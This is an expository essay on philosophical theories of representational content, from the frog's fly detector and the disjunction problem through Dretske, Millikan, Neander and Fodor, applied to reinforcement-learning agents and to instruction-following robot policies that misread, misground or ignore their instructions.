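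Lettvin and colleagues were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers", but their rule was to name a fibre after the quality that excites it most. That rule leads to "convexity", a property of outlines, whereas "bug" refers to what the frog needs. Much of the philosophical dispute is about which way of naming is right.

Even "small" overstates what the fibre detects, because the fibre responds to the angle an object covers rather than its actual size. A fly 3 millimetres long and 18 centimetres away covers about one degree, and so does a bird 17 centimetres long and 10 metres away. The frog lay still throughout the recordings, so the link between these fibres and snapping was an inference.

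The neurobiologist Jörg-Peter Ewert later moved cardboard strips past toads and found that the toads hunted a strip moving lengthways, as a worm does, but not the same strip moving broadside on. Some cells in the optic tectum, the part of the brain that receives fibres from the eye, also respond more strongly to the lengthways movement, and they respond to wormlike objects whether or not these are prey. The philosophers' usual phrase, "small dark moving thing", is therefore shorthand for a more specific pattern, at least in toads.

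### Whether the pellet fools the frog

Suppose an experimenter rolls a lead pellet past a frog, the detector fires, and the frog snaps at the pellet. Whether the frog has misperceived the pellet depends on the signal's content, which is what the signal represents to be the case. The signal is correct if that is the case and mistaken if not.

| Content of the signal | Fly | Dangled meat | Pellet |
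|---|---|---|---|
| Fly | Correct | Mistaken | Mistaken |
| Food | Correct | Correct | Mistaken |
| Small dark moving thing | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Fly or pellet | Correct | Mistaken | Correct |

The frog does the same thing in every row. If the signal means "small dark moving thing", the frog has perceived the pellet correctly but gets no food from it.

The fourth row, though it looks silly, follows from a simple theory of content on which a signal means whatever causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the example of Joan, who sees a small fox and believes that there is a cat. If her belief means whatever causes beliefs of that type, she believes that there is a cat or a small fox, which is true. In the same way, a pellet that sets off the frog's signal changes the content to "fly or pellet", and a bit of meat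 changes it to "fly or pellet or meat". No signal can be an error on this theory, because everything that causes it becomes part of its content.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor made this well known in 1984 as the disjunction problem, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*. (A disjunction is a statement of the form "A or B".) A theory that solves it has to identify which of a signal's causes the signal is about, without assuming that the signal already means something.

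### Dretske and the function of indicating

Fred Dretske started from the idea that some states carry reliable information about others. In his terms, a signal R indicates a condition C if C holds and

$$P(C\mid R)=1$$

given suitable background conditions. Indication can't be false, because a signal indicates only what is actually so. But something can have a function and fail to perform it. A damaged pineal gland still has the function of secreting melatonin, because past glands helped their owners by doing so and natural selection preserved them for it. Dretske therefore proposed that a signal represents what it has the function of indicating. When it fires and that condition does not hold, it misrepresents.

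He illustrated a difficulty in his own proposal with bacteria that live in mud on the sea floor. Oxygen harms them, and tiny magnets inside them steer them down along the earth's magnetic field to where there is little oxygen. If someone holds a bar magnet above them, they swim up and die. The bacteria have misrepresented where the oxygen-free mud is if their magnets have the function of indicating it. But the magnets indicate the mud only by indicating the direction of the local magnetic field, so their function may equally be to indicate the field. In that case the bacteria made no mistake, because the bar magnet did change the local field. The frog's signal likewise indicates food, if at all, by indicating a dark speck, and it indicates the speck by way of a pattern of light on the retina.

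In reply, Dretske restricted his theory to creatures that can learn new ways of detecting the same thing. If an animal can learn to recognise food by sight, by smell and by the sound of a bowl, no fixed list of cues covers everything its signal responds to, but all the cues indicate food. This restriction may work for a dog, but it excludes the frog. Lettvin and colleagues thought that the frog's four detectors were genetically built in, and when they cut the optic nerve, the fibres grew back into the same four layers of the brain. Dretske later appears to have dropped learning as a general requirement for content, which reopens the original question about the frog.

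Requiring a probability of 1 causes trouble too. If one speck in a hundred is a drifting seed, the signal does not indicate food unless the background conditions exclude seeds. Excluding them looks like a way of deciding in advance what the signal is about.

### Millikan and what the tongue needs

Ruth Millikan looked at how the animal uses the signal. On her theory, every representation has a producer that makes it and a consumer that responds to it. In the frog, the producer is the visual system and the consumer is the machinery that shoots out the tongue. Selection preserved that machinery because it fed frogs, which it did when there was food where the signal placed it. That match explains the machinery's success, so for Millikan the signal means that there is frog food at that place and time, and it is false when the frog is responding to a pellet.

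The same reasoning applies to signals between animals. In *Teleosemantics*, David Papineau, who holds a related view, describes the alarm calls of vervet monkeys. The monkeys run into trees at one call, look up at another and look down at a third. These responses would protect them from leopards, eagles and snakes respectively, so the calls mean leopard, eagle and snake, regardless of what the caller saw.

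Millikan's theory doesn't require the signal to be reliable. *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (Millikan 1995) gives the example of the eyeblink reflex, which may fire uselessly many times for each time it keeps something out of the eye. Suppose that a snap uses one unit of a frog's energy and a fly supplies 30. Snapping then gains the frog energy on average if more than one speck in 30 is edible, so selection could preserve a signal that was false nine times out of ten.

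One objection is that the theory requires a more specific meaning than "food". Eating an infected fly did not help past frogs, nor did eating a healthy fly when a crow was standing nearby, so the signal ought to mean "uninfected food with no crow about". Millikan replied that the visual system could have the function of producing such a specific signal only if something reaching the eye carried information about infections and crows, and nothing does. The reply is sensible, but it appeals to the system that produces the signal, whereas her theory seemed to base meaning on the system that uses it. Critics have questioned whether her original account allows this.

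Paul Pietroski's objection about the kimu, an invented species, is harder to dismiss. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them an inner state that red things cause. They enjoy this state, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to see the red sunrise. Their predators, the snorf, hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only because the climbers avoid them. On Millikan's theory, the state means something like "no snorf here" and has nothing to do with red. Yet a kimu may never have seen a snorf, and if someone planted a red flag in a crowd of snorf, it would walk over to the flag.

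Millikan accepted that the state is about snorf. She argued that what causes a representation can differ from what it represents, since otherwise no animal could represent food as nourishing. A tortoise cannot see nourishment, but that is what it needs from its food. The argument is fair for food but less persuasive for the kimu, because all their behaviour tracks red, including the behaviour that gets them eaten.

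### Neander and what the eye was selected to respond to

Karen Neander drew the opposite conclusion about the frog from the same evolutionary history. On her account, a visual system's function is to respond to certain things, in the sense that they cause it to enter a certain state. Selection can favour only a sensitivity that ancestral animals had. No frog's eye has ever been sensitive to nutritional value, because nutrients don't affect the light that reaches it. Frogs' eyes were sensitive to small, dark, moving things, and selection preserved that sensitivity because such things were often food. The signal therefore means "small dark moving thing", and the kimu's state means "red" for the same reason.

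Neander added a further condition, under which the frog's signal is about the speck rather than the pattern of light on its retina. The visual system was also selected to respond to patterns of light, but only as a means of responding to specks, not the other way round. When two causes are related in this way, Neander took the signal to be about the more distant one.

On this theory, a healthy frog that fills its stomach with pellets has not misperceived anything. Some philosophers thought this refuted the theory, since a representation that can never be mistaken is hardly a representation. Neander replied that the frog's signal can still be mistaken. Frogs with damage to the thalamus, a region of the forebrain, try to catch an experimenter's hand or even their own limbs, and if the signal fires for something large and looming, it misrepresents that object. She also argued that scientific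 explanations of vision need this kind of content, because on the mainstream view a visual system represents an object's surface features before any deeper property that matters for survival.

Her reply still allows for error, but in cases other than the one that started the argument. Other critics have asked whether her condition about distance follows from her basic idea. Artiga and Sebastián argue more broadly, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, that recent theories based on information neither fully solve the problem of error nor reliably place content at the right distance.

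Neander and Millikan agree about why frogs have the detector. It was selected because it responded to specks, the frog caught them, they nourished the frog, and the frog left more offspring. Neander takes the signal's content from the response to specks, and Millikan takes it from the nourishment. Both could be right about different states in an animal with more stages of processing. A cat, for example, might see a small moving shape and then judge that it is a mouse. The frog's behaviour can be explained without a second state of that kind.

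### Fodor's objection and his alternative

Fodor doubted that natural selection could decide between such contents at all. His argument runs as follows.

1. Suppose that in the frog's pond all flies are small dark moving things and all small dark moving things are flies.
2. A frog that snaps at flies then snaps at exactly the same things as a frog that snaps at small dark moving things, and eats equally well.
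3. Selection therefore favours both descriptions of the frog's behaviour equally.
4. So if a signal's content depends on what the detector was selected for, nothing makes it "fly" instead of "small dark moving thing".

Fodor knew that the first premise was unrealistic, but it simplifies the argument, which needs only that the two descriptions applied to the same things wherever selection took place. The usual reply is to reject the third premise, because selection is a causal process and properties that always occur together can still have different effects. The speck's darkness makes the detector fire, and its nutrients feed the frog. But this reply leaves two answers to what the signal is about, one for each effect, so it leads back to the disagreement between Neander and Millikan.

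Fodor's alternative, first published in 1987, leaves history out. It starts from what he called robustness. Lancaster University's course notes, *Fodor*, explain this as the way a symbol can mean "cow" even though other things sometimes cause it. Suppose a horse on a dark night makes someone think "cow". The horse does so only because cows cause that thought and the horse looks like one. If cows did not cause the thought, horses at night would not either, but cows would still cause it if horses stopped doing so. Fodor called this asymmetric dependence, and on his theory a symbol means the thing whose power to cause it does not depend on the others.

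For the frog, the theory gives the same result as Neander's. Flies and pellets both set off the signal because they are small, dark and moving. If flies turned white, other specks would still set it off, but if specks in general stopped setting it off, flies would too. The signal therefore means "speck", so it is not in error when a pellet sets it off.

But specks also depend on something, because they set off the signal only by casting a certain pattern of light on the retina. The same test then seems to make the signal about the pattern. For a person thinking about cows, one can give Dretske's reply that there is no single pattern, since people recognise cows by sight, sound and smell and can learn new ways. A frog that hunts by sight has far fewer ways to recognise its prey. Critics also object that the theory begs the question, because the only apparent reason for horses to depend on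 cows in this way is that the thought already means "cow". A defender can answer that the dependence is a fact about what would cause what, and that the theory states it without mentioning meaning, but this doesn't explain why the dependence exists.

Nicholas Agar thinks the frog's signal means "small dark moving food", and Manolo Martínez prefers something close to "fly". Daniel Dennett considers it harmless if the signal has no determinate content. Frances Egan, in a comment on *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, goes further and doubts that any existing theory of this kind yields contents as precise as those we ascribe to thoughts. Buckner, in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, finds that theories based on an animal's evolutionary or learning history face a persistent tension between giving a signal a definite content and allowing it to be wrong. The frog is an example, because if its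 signal has the content that best fits the detector, the frog makes no mistake about the pellet.

### Signals that describe and direct

All these theories treat the frog's signal as something like a belief, a state that is true or false. But the signal also makes the frog snap. Millikan thought that simple signals often both represent how things are and direct what the animal does.

Millikan explains the two jobs with an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A list of groceries can be a shopping list or an inventory. When the list doesn't match what is in the bag, the mistake is in the contents of the bag if the list is a shopping list, and in the list if it is an inventory. Millikan calls the first kind of representation directive and the second descriptive. Desires are directive and beliefs are descriptive. She calls a representation that is both "pushmi-pullyu", after the animal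 with a head at each end in the Doctor Dolittle stories.

Millikan's simplest case is the call a hen gives when she finds food. The call's function is to bring the chicks to the food, so its directive content is "come here now and eat". It can perform that function properly only if food is there, so its descriptive content is "here's food now". Millikan assumes that the call leads directly to running, without the chick first forming a belief that there is food, recalling a desire to eat, and working out that it should run.

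Millikan considers pushmi-pullyu representations such as the call more primitive than beliefs or desires, rather than a belief and a desire packed together. A pure belief about where food is can guide the chick only when combined with a goal, and a goal can guide it only when combined with a fact. An animal that had the two separately would therefore need the ability to draw practical conclusions from them. The chick can respond to the call without that ability, which is why Millikan considers the call more primitive.

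The frog's signal fits this account if its only job is to guide the tongue. In that case, the frog has no separate belief that food is there and desire to snap at it, so it would be wrong to call the signal either one. In the key-versus-colour example, each agent's score for an object was the product of a probability and a value, whereas a frog of this kind would have only the score, with no separate probability or value.

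On Millikan's view, the frog can be wrong about the world without having a separate belief. When the target is a pellet, the signal's descriptive content, that there is food, is false. Whether the frog also fails to do what the signal directs depends on the directive content. It succeeds if that content is "snap there" and fails if it is "eat what is there". The frog's error about the world doesn't establish whether it wanted the wrong thing.

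Real frogs may be less simple. A frog that has just eaten is less inclined to snap at the same speck. If the detector fires as before and only the response changes, then something besides the signal affects whether the frog acts, and it works a little like a desire. One could instead say that fullness blocks a signal that still directs the frog to snap. Describing the frog in terms of belief and desire becomes more useful the more ways it uses the signal. Millikan similarly argues that a honeybee may mark the location of nectar on a map in its head, but if it only ever uses the mark to fly there, the mark is a pushmi-pullyu representation too. As far as anyone has shown, the same is true of the signal that tracks cheese in the maze-solving network.

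### This ring or any ring like it

So far, any fly would do for the frog. People sometimes want a particular thing, and this changes what counts as going to the wrong one. The philosopher W. V. Quine illustrated the difference with a man who wants a sloop, a kind of sailing boat. There may be a certain sloop that he wants, or he may want relief from having no sloop, in which case any will do. In logical notation, the two are

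$$\exists x\,[\text{Sloop}(x)\wedge \text{Wants}(\text{Has}(x))]$$

$$\text{Wants}\big(\exists x\,[\text{Sloop}(x)\wedge \text{Has}(x)]\big)$$

where ∃x means "there is something, x, such that". In the first line, the boat is already picked out before the wanting begins. In the second, the description "sloop" is part of what he wants. Philosophers call the first desire *de re* (about the thing) and the second *de dicto* (about what is said).

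Suppose a woman loses her wedding ring, finds a perfect replica and takes it for her own. She sees its colour, size and engraving correctly, but she is wrong about which ring it is, and better eyesight would not reveal her mistake. If she had wanted any ring that looked like hers, the replica would have satisfied her. Someone who watched her pick it up could not tell whether she wanted her own ring or any ring that looked like it. They would have to see what she did after learning that it was a replica.

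Wanting a particular thing requires some way of keeping track of it, and the frog has very little ability to do this. Lettvin and colleagues noted that it remembers a moving object only while the object stays in view and nothing distracts the frog. Similarly, the convexity detector keeps firing after a disc stops moving, but a tenth of a second of darkness ends the firing for good. If one fly replaced another in that time, nothing in the fibre would register the exchange. At most, then, the frog wants a particular speck for as long as it can see it, and after that any speck would satisfy it equally well.

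Saying that an animal wants whatever fits a description leaves open which description it is. The pellet fits "small dark moving thing" but not "food". An agent can also want a kind of thing, which is broader than wanting one individual but different from wanting anything with a certain appearance. Many philosophers think that people who used the word "water" in 1700 were already referring to H₂O, although nobody knew its composition. They recognised water by its look and taste but accepted that a liquid with the same look and taste might not be water. Someone who wants water in this sense uses its appearance only as evidence that it is water. Similarly, an agent that wants keys in general, and finds them by their yellow colour, will accept any key but can still mistake a yellow ball for one.

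### When training takes the place of natural selection

Selection-based theories need a process that keeps features because of their effects. Training does this too, and faster than natural selection. Dretske already relied on learning in animals. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022) explains his theory of agency with the example of a bird that pecks at red pellets, finds them tasty and learns to pick them out. Learning has connected a visual state to pecking because that state correlated with red pellets. For Dretske, the state now represents red pellets, and the bird pecks because of what the state represents.

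Butlin objects that this makes too many things agents. An image classifier learns to answer "panda" because an internal pattern goes with pictures of pandas, so it meets Dretske's conditions, yet it pursues nothing. In its training, each picture comes with the correct label, and its answer has no effect on which picture comes next. Reinforcement learning differs on both points. The agent's action changes what it meets next, and the reward doesn't reveal which action would have been correct. A common method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the reward that will follow from action a in situation s, and adjusts it in proportion to

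$$r+\gamma\,Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)$$

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next situation, a′ is the best action there, and γ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards. If touching a key earns 1 and ends the episode, and γ is 0.9, the last step towards the key comes to be worth 1, the step before it 0.9, and the one before that 0.81. The earlier steps earn nothing themselves, but the agent ends up taking them because they lead to the reward.

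Butlin holds that a whole system has a goal, rather than just parts with functions, because of this sensitivity to later consequences. A heart has a function but no goal. The husky classifier would have no goal either, which fits with how hard it is to find one in it. For the same reason, a language model trained only to predict the next word has no goals, though Butlin notes that some models later receive reinforcement learning.

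On Butlin's account, whether a system is an agent depends on its history. Suppose engineers train a second network to copy the key-fetching agent by showing it situations labelled with the agent's actions. The copy behaves identically, but Butlin denies that it is an agent, because its own training was not sensitive to the outcomes of its actions. An agent whose training has stopped still counts as an agent, because its past training explains what it does.

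On Butlin's account, the agent's goal is greater reward over an episode. An agent that runs past the coin in CoinRun therefore fails by a standard set by its own training. Langosco and colleagues describe goal misgeneralization as success at some other goal. That must be a goal in a different sense, one that depends on the agent's present behaviour. Butlin says that people use the word "goal" in several ways and that his account covers only one.

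The theories of content also apply to the room with the yellow ball. Fodor had to imagine a pond where two descriptions always fit the same things, but a designer can build such an environment, as the designer of the rooms with yellow keys did. Suppose her reward program checks whether the object the agent touches is a key. On Millikan's theory, the agent succeeded in the past because it reached keys, so its signal means "key" and is false when the ball triggers it. On Neander's theory, training strengthened a response to yellow, so the signal means "yellow thing" and is correct when the ball triggers it.

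A second designer whose program checks for yellow instead would get an identical network from those rooms. If content depends on what the reward responded to, the first network misperceives the ball and the second perceives it correctly. The designers' wishes don't matter on this view. If the first designer had wanted keys but written a program that checked for yellow, her network would perceive the ball correctly, and the mistake would be in her program.

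Many people find it hard to believe that two identical networks could differ in this way. Donald Davidson's story of Swampman raises the same worry. Particles in a swamp collide by chance and form an exact replica of Davidson, which talks as he does and fools his friends. Theories based on selection imply that the replica has no beliefs, since nothing in it was selected for anything. Millikan and Neander accepted this, arguing that the appearance of design misleads us and that biology has other kinds that depend on history, such as species and offspring. Neander's theory doesn't imply that the two networks differ, because training strengthened the same response in both. But it does imply that a third network with the same weights would have no content if someone had typed them in at random.

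An engineer who has the network but lost the reward program could not find out by experiment which of the two programs trained it. She could rerun the training with each program, which nobody can do with the evolution of frogs, but that would not help her either.

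## Robots that are told what to fetch and take something else

Nobody told the agents in the earlier cases what to reach, so observers had to infer it from the agents' behaviour and history. A household robot can be told to "pick up the red mug". If it comes back with a bowl, whether it made an error of perception depends on what it does with the instruction. If the robot adopts the instruction as its goal, then, in the terms used for agents A and B, it gives the red mug a value of 1 and everything else a value of 0, and only the detector can be at fault.

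### From a sentence and a picture to a movement

A language-conditioned agent has a policy that takes both an instruction and the agent's observations as input. In 2017, Karl Moritz Hermann and colleagues at DeepMind trained such an agent in simulated three-dimensional rooms, rewarding it for picking up the object described in a short written instruction. BabyAI, a set of grid-world tasks released in 2018, used instructions such as "go to the red ball" in rooms with coloured keys, balls and boxes. Both projects paired similar rooms with many different instructions, so an agent that ignored the instructions would often have gone to the wrong object.

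Much recent work on instructed robots uses vision-language-action models, or VLAs. Engineers start with a vision-language model, a network trained on pictures and text to answer questions about images, which can often locate an object from its name. They then train it on recordings of robot arms performing tasks, each labelled with an instruction such as "put the carrot on the plate". This training, known as imitation learning, adjusts the network until its movements resemble the recorded ones, usually without any reward. On Butlin's account, a system trained only by imitation has no goals, but one can still ask which object its behaviour is directed at.

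A widely studied VLA called π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, turns words and pictures into movement as follows.

1. It divides each camera image into patches and represents each patch, and each piece of the instruction, as a list of numbers called a token.
2. Over many layers, the tokens take in information from one another through a process called attention. A patch that shows a mug can take in information from the word "mug".
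3. A further set of tokens stands for the robot's next movements, which start as random noise. The network reads the other tokens and predicts a velocity v, the direction in which to change the noisy movements A. It then takes a small step δ in that direction, and repeats this several times:

$$A_{\text{new}}=A_{\text{old}}+\delta\,v$$

4. The result is a sequence of ten movements of the gripper. The robot carries out five of them, takes new pictures and starts again.

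This procedure treats the instruction as an input alongside the pictures, without marking it as the goal. Training keeps any way of combining the two that reproduces the recordings.

### When the words add nothing

*CAST* (Glossop, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a quantity from information theory, I(a; ℓ | o), to describe when a robot will learn to follow language. It is the amount of information that the instruction ℓ gives about the action a once the observation o is known. Suppose every recording from one kitchen shows the arm picking up the red mug. The movement is already predictable from the picture of the kitchen, so the words add 0 bits. If half the recordings from the same view showed the arm picking up a bowl instead, the two movements would be equally likely given the picture, and the words would add 1 bit. Ignoring the words makes a network worse at imitating the recordings only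 in the second case.

Real recordings often resemble the first case. *LangGap* (2026) cites an audit of VLA training data which found that fewer than 2% of the instructions were linguistically unique. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, examined a collection of over a million recordings that many laboratories had pooled. Each laboratory had mostly filmed its own few tasks from its own viewpoints, so the look of a scene gives away the task. For two sets of recordings with no viewpoints or tasks in common, they derived the strength of this link on a scale from 0 to 1:

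$$\bar I=\frac{4}{C+4}$$

C is the total variety, in bits, of viewpoints and tasks within the two sets. If each set has one viewpoint and one task, C is 0 and the link is perfect. If each has four equally common viewpoints and four equally common tasks, the viewpoints and the tasks each add 2 bits per set, so C is 8 and the link falls to a third.

The formula assumes that any task in a set can occur with any of that set's viewpoints. Xing and colleagues raised the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own viewpoint. The added variety made the viewpoint a better cue to the task, and a small VLA's success on new combinations of task and viewpoint fell to zero.

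They also trained π0, the predecessor of π0.5, on a real robot arm with two cameras. During training, one instruction always came with the view from camera A, and another with the view from camera B. When the robot was then given B's instruction with the view from A, it carried out A's instruction.

### Three ways to take the wrong object

A robot may take the wrong object because it misunderstands the instruction. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Intention to Execution*, tested VLAs on INT-ACT, a set of 50 simulated tasks. They recorded whether the gripper came close to the correct object at any point and whether the robot completed the task. In some tests, they changed the wording of the instruction but not the requested object. With less familiar verbs, the model SpatialVLA approached the correct object in 52% of episodes, down from 100%. With an added phrase telling the robot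 not to use some irrelevant object, a version of π0 fell from 96% to 72%.

In misgrounding, the robot links the words to the wrong thing in the scene. Fang, Zhang and colleagues asked robots to put a carton of orange juice on a plate and placed an orange nearby. All the models they tested in this scene often moved an object other than the carton. In another scene, a toy rabbit caused similar errors when the instruction described a carrot as a rabbit's favourite vegetable. Neither the toy rabbit nor the indirect description had caused many such errors alone. The vision-language model underlying π0 did fairly well on simple questions about these instructions and objects, so the robots' training may have weakened an ability the model already had.

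A robot may also ignore the instruction and act on the scene alone. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) replaced an instruction to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket with strings of letters such as "xxx". The arm followed nearly the same path and still picked up the salad dressing.

The boundary between misunderstanding and misgrounding is blurry. A robot that is asked for orange juice and picks up an orange may have interpreted the request as one for an orange, or it may have understood the request and mistaken the orange for the juice. Asking for "the carton" instead would help distinguish the two, because a robot that then chose correctly would have been misled by the word "orange" the first time.

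These failures are different from clumsiness. Averaged over all the tasks, π0 approached the correct object in 84.5% of episodes but completed the task in only 30.4%, so a low success rate does not establish that a robot went for the wrong thing. Measuring closeness can overstate how often a robot went for the correct object, because it counts episodes in which the gripper passed that object on its way to another.

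### A mug, a bowl and four tests

Suppose a robot has trained at a table with a red mug on the left and a yellow bowl on the right, and the instruction there was always "pick up the red mug". At another table, it learned to pick up the yellow bowl, which stood at the back. Five policies would all fetch the mug at the first table. The following changes to that table, or to the instruction given there, would show which one the robot learned.

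| What the robot goes by | "Pick up the yellow bowl" | Mug and bowl swap places, "red mug" | Nonsense instruction | Mug removed, red ball added elsewhere, "red mug" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The named object | Bowl | Mug, on the right | No clear prediction | Should take nothing |
| A misunderstood word ("bowl" treated as "mug") | Mug | Mug, on the right | No clear prediction | Should take nothing |
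| A misgrounded phrase ("red mug" linked to anything red) | Bowl | Mug, on the right | No clear prediction | Red ball |
| The scene alone | Mug | Bowl, on the left | Mug | Empty space on the left |
| A place recalled from the words | Empty space at the back | Bowl, on the left | No clear prediction | Empty space on the left |

The last row describes a possibility that the three failures leave out. The robot responds to the instruction, but it associates the words "yellow bowl" with the place where the bowl used to be instead of searching for the bowl.

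A robot's response to a nonsense instruction is, alone, weak evidence that it ignores what it is told. A robot that repeats its trained task after receiving "xxx" may be relying on the scene because it has nothing else to go by, and it might still follow a meaningful request. Testing this requires asking it for something different.

### Blank instructions and new requests

Most of the evidence comes from LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. Zhou and colleagues point out that its test tasks repeat the training tasks with tiny changes in where the objects stand, so a robot can do well by repeating what it learned. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran the usual tasks without instructions. They then gave instructions that asked for something new and recorded which objects the gripper touched.

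| Model | Success, usual instruction | Success, no instruction | New request: touched the named object | New request: touched the object of the trained task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.1% | 4.7% | 83.6% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 18.5% | 28.8% | 63.0% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 51.7% | 30.8% | 65.6% |

The averages for missing instructions combine groups of tasks with very different results. In the Object group, where each scene goes with one request, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 98.2% of the time without instructions. In the Goal group, where the scene stays the same and only the instructions distinguish the ten tasks, it succeeded 10.0% of the time, about what one would expect if it always carried out one of the ten.

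*Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports the same contrast for a modified π0 that always received a generic command such as "do something". The model succeeded in 96.2% of Object tasks and 5.4% of Goal tasks.

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) also found that OpenVLA-OFT did as well on the Object tasks without instructions as with them. They report a serious decline only in tasks with several stages, where Fang, Feng and colleagues found a small one, but the two groups agree about new requests. When Fei and colleagues asked for tomato sauce in a scene where the request had always been for alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the robots tended to fetch the soup.

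The robot seems drawn to the object from its trained task. When Fang, Feng and colleagues removed that object from some of their scenes, the three models touched the requested object 64.4% of the time on average, up from 39.0%. Some of this gain may have come from having one fewer object in the scene.

These results also explain why a good score on reworded instructions can mislead. Rewording doesn't change which object is requested, so a robot that ignores language does just as well. OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded 81.5% of the time when Fei and colleagues reworded its instructions, down from 97.1%, although it hardly responded when the request itself changed. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that a newer model, ABot-M0, completed 96.75% of the standard LIBERO tasks and 83.86% of the LIBERO-Plus variants with reworded instructions. ABot-M0 may follow language much better than OpenVLA-OFT, but this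 test would not show it. *RoboSeed* warns against treating the comparison as proof that the model understands all variations in language.

### Moved and missing objects

Zhou and colleagues removed the bottle of salad dressing without changing the instruction. The arm still reached for the place where the bottle usually stood and closed on nothing. When they put a can of alphabet soup there, the arm took the soup. The second result could have been misgrounding, since a robot might confuse one container with another, but in the first case there was no object there to mistake for the bottle.

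To separate the influence of the scene from that of the instruction, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, tested six vision-language-action models (VLAs) and recorded where the gripper first closed. When they swapped the positions of the requested object and another object, five of the models almost always closed the gripper where the requested object had been. The sixth, π0.5, usually did the same but reached the requested object in its new position in 42 of 200 episodes.

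They then left the objects in place and requested a different one. OpenVLA-OFT and two other models still went where the scene's original task would have taken them. π0, a variant called π0-FAST and, in most episodes, π0.5 went to where the requested object had stood during its own training task. These three models had learned to use the words as directions to a place, rather than ignoring them.

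This seems to conflict with Fang, Feng and colleagues' finding that a new request usually led π0.5 to touch the object of the trained task. The difference may arise partly because they often asked for things that had only been in the background during training. The robot had not learned where to reach for such an object, so it may have relied on the scene to choose a target.

Zhang and colleagues also moved objects to new positions, leaving their old places empty, and found that robots reached them less often the further they had been moved. π0.5 reached every object that had moved less than 20 centimetres, 55% of those that had moved 20 to 30, and 24% of those that had moved further. For π0-FAST, the figures were 80%, 50% and 3%. The arm may first head for the remembered place and then use what its cameras show nearby to correct the final approach. A robot that does this will appear to be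 searching for the object as long as the object is close to its old place.

### One instruction, two routes

We can't tell from the gripper's path alone whether π0.5 fails to find the moved object or finds it and goes elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues measured attention, which passes information between image patches and the words for an object. When they moved a wine bottle, the share of this attention on the bottle's new position rose from 0% to 30% in π0.5. In π0 and π0-FAST, the attention did not shift to the new position.

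Attention shows where information could flow, but not whether that information affects the arm. The researchers therefore blocked each of two routes from the instruction to the movement. In what they call the grounding pathway, information passes from the words to the image patches and then to the movement tokens. In the direct pathway, it passes straight from the words to the movement tokens.

They counted how often the robot reached a moved object in 200 episodes, excluding reaches it could have made by going to the place it was trained to go for another task. The robot made 29 such reaches with the network intact, none with the grounding pathway blocked, and 64 with the direct pathway blocked. Blocking the direct pathway had little effect in the original scenes, where the robot still reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes.

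The network evidently locates the bottle, and that location influences the arm, but the same instruction also pulls the arm towards where the bottle used to be. The mouse in the cheese maze was also pulled two ways, but in π0.5 both pulls come from the instruction. During training both pulls were towards the same spot, so nothing in the recordings favoured one over the other.

The robot fails to reach other objects for a different reason. The words "BBQ sauce" directed little more attention to the bottle of sauce than the names of other objects did, and strengthening the grounding pathway did not help the robot reach it. This looks like misgrounding, whereas with alphabet soup and butter the network finds the object but that information is overridden. In all three cases, an observer would only see the arm go to the wrong place.

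### Changing what the robot learns from

Some repairs change the recordings used for training. Fang, Zhang and colleagues tried to improve π0's understanding of words by training a version of it on paraphrased instructions. Unfamiliar verbs then no longer reduced how often it approached the correct object, which stayed at 98.6%. But a phrase about what not to use still lowered the rate from 96.9% to 78.1%, so the training had taught it to follow more wordings of the same request without teaching it how negation works.

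Xing and colleagues added recordings of a third object, filmed from both cameras. The view no longer determined the task, so this repair mainly made the robot rely more on the instruction. The robot's success on new combinations of view and instruction rose from 20% to 75%, and its tendency to carry out the wrong task, which people rated from 0 to 1, fell from 0.6 to 0. Generating artificial pictures of each scene from the other camera's position helped less, with 55% success. That repair acts partly on perception, because the network learns what one scene looks like from two sides.

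CAST, a method from Glossop and colleagues, adds new instructions and movements to a robot's training data. A vision-language model takes a recording and proposes something else the robot could have done at that point. If the robot put corn in a pot and there was also a plate, the new label might be "put the corn on the plate". A simpler policy that follows short commands such as "move the corn to the plate" then generates the movements. Because the training data now pair one picture with several instructions and movements, the network can't imitate them all while ignoring the words. It also has to link each word to the right object to tell the plate from the pot, so CAST affects grounding as well as how much weight the network gives the instruction.

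The method is imprecise. When 11 people checked samples of the labels for a wheeled robot, they judged only about 70% of the invented ones correct. Glossop and colleagues still found a clear improvement with a real robot arm, tested on six tasks with ten trials each. When there were other objects it could have taken, the arm succeeded about twice as often as one trained without the invented labels. Without such objects, the two did about equally well. One would expect this if the method affects how the robot uses the instruction, because a robot can manage without an instruction when there is only one thing to do in the scene.

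### Turning up the instruction

Fang, Feng and colleagues proposed a repair that needs no new recordings. Their method, counterfactual action guidance, computes one movement with the instruction and one without, and exaggerates the difference:

$$a=a_{\text{without}}+\omega\,(a_{\text{with}}-a_{\text{without}})$$

Suppose the scene alone would move the gripper 10 centimetres to the left, and adding the instruction reduces this to 2. The instruction has shifted the movement 8 centimetres to the right. With ω at 1.5, the method multiplies that shift by 1.5, so the gripper moves 2 centimetres to the right (−10 + 1.5 × 8 = 2). The method changes only the weight of the instruction. With new requests, it raised the rate at which π0.5 touched the named object from 30.8% to 40.5%, and to 46.3% when a separately trained network supplied the movement based on the scene alone.

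Giving the instruction more weight does not help if the model associates the instruction with the wrong place. When Zhang and colleagues applied this method to π0.5 in scenes where objects had been moved, its reaches for the alphabet soup fell from 21 to 5 in 50 episodes. The gripper mostly closed on the butter, which was now where the soup had been.

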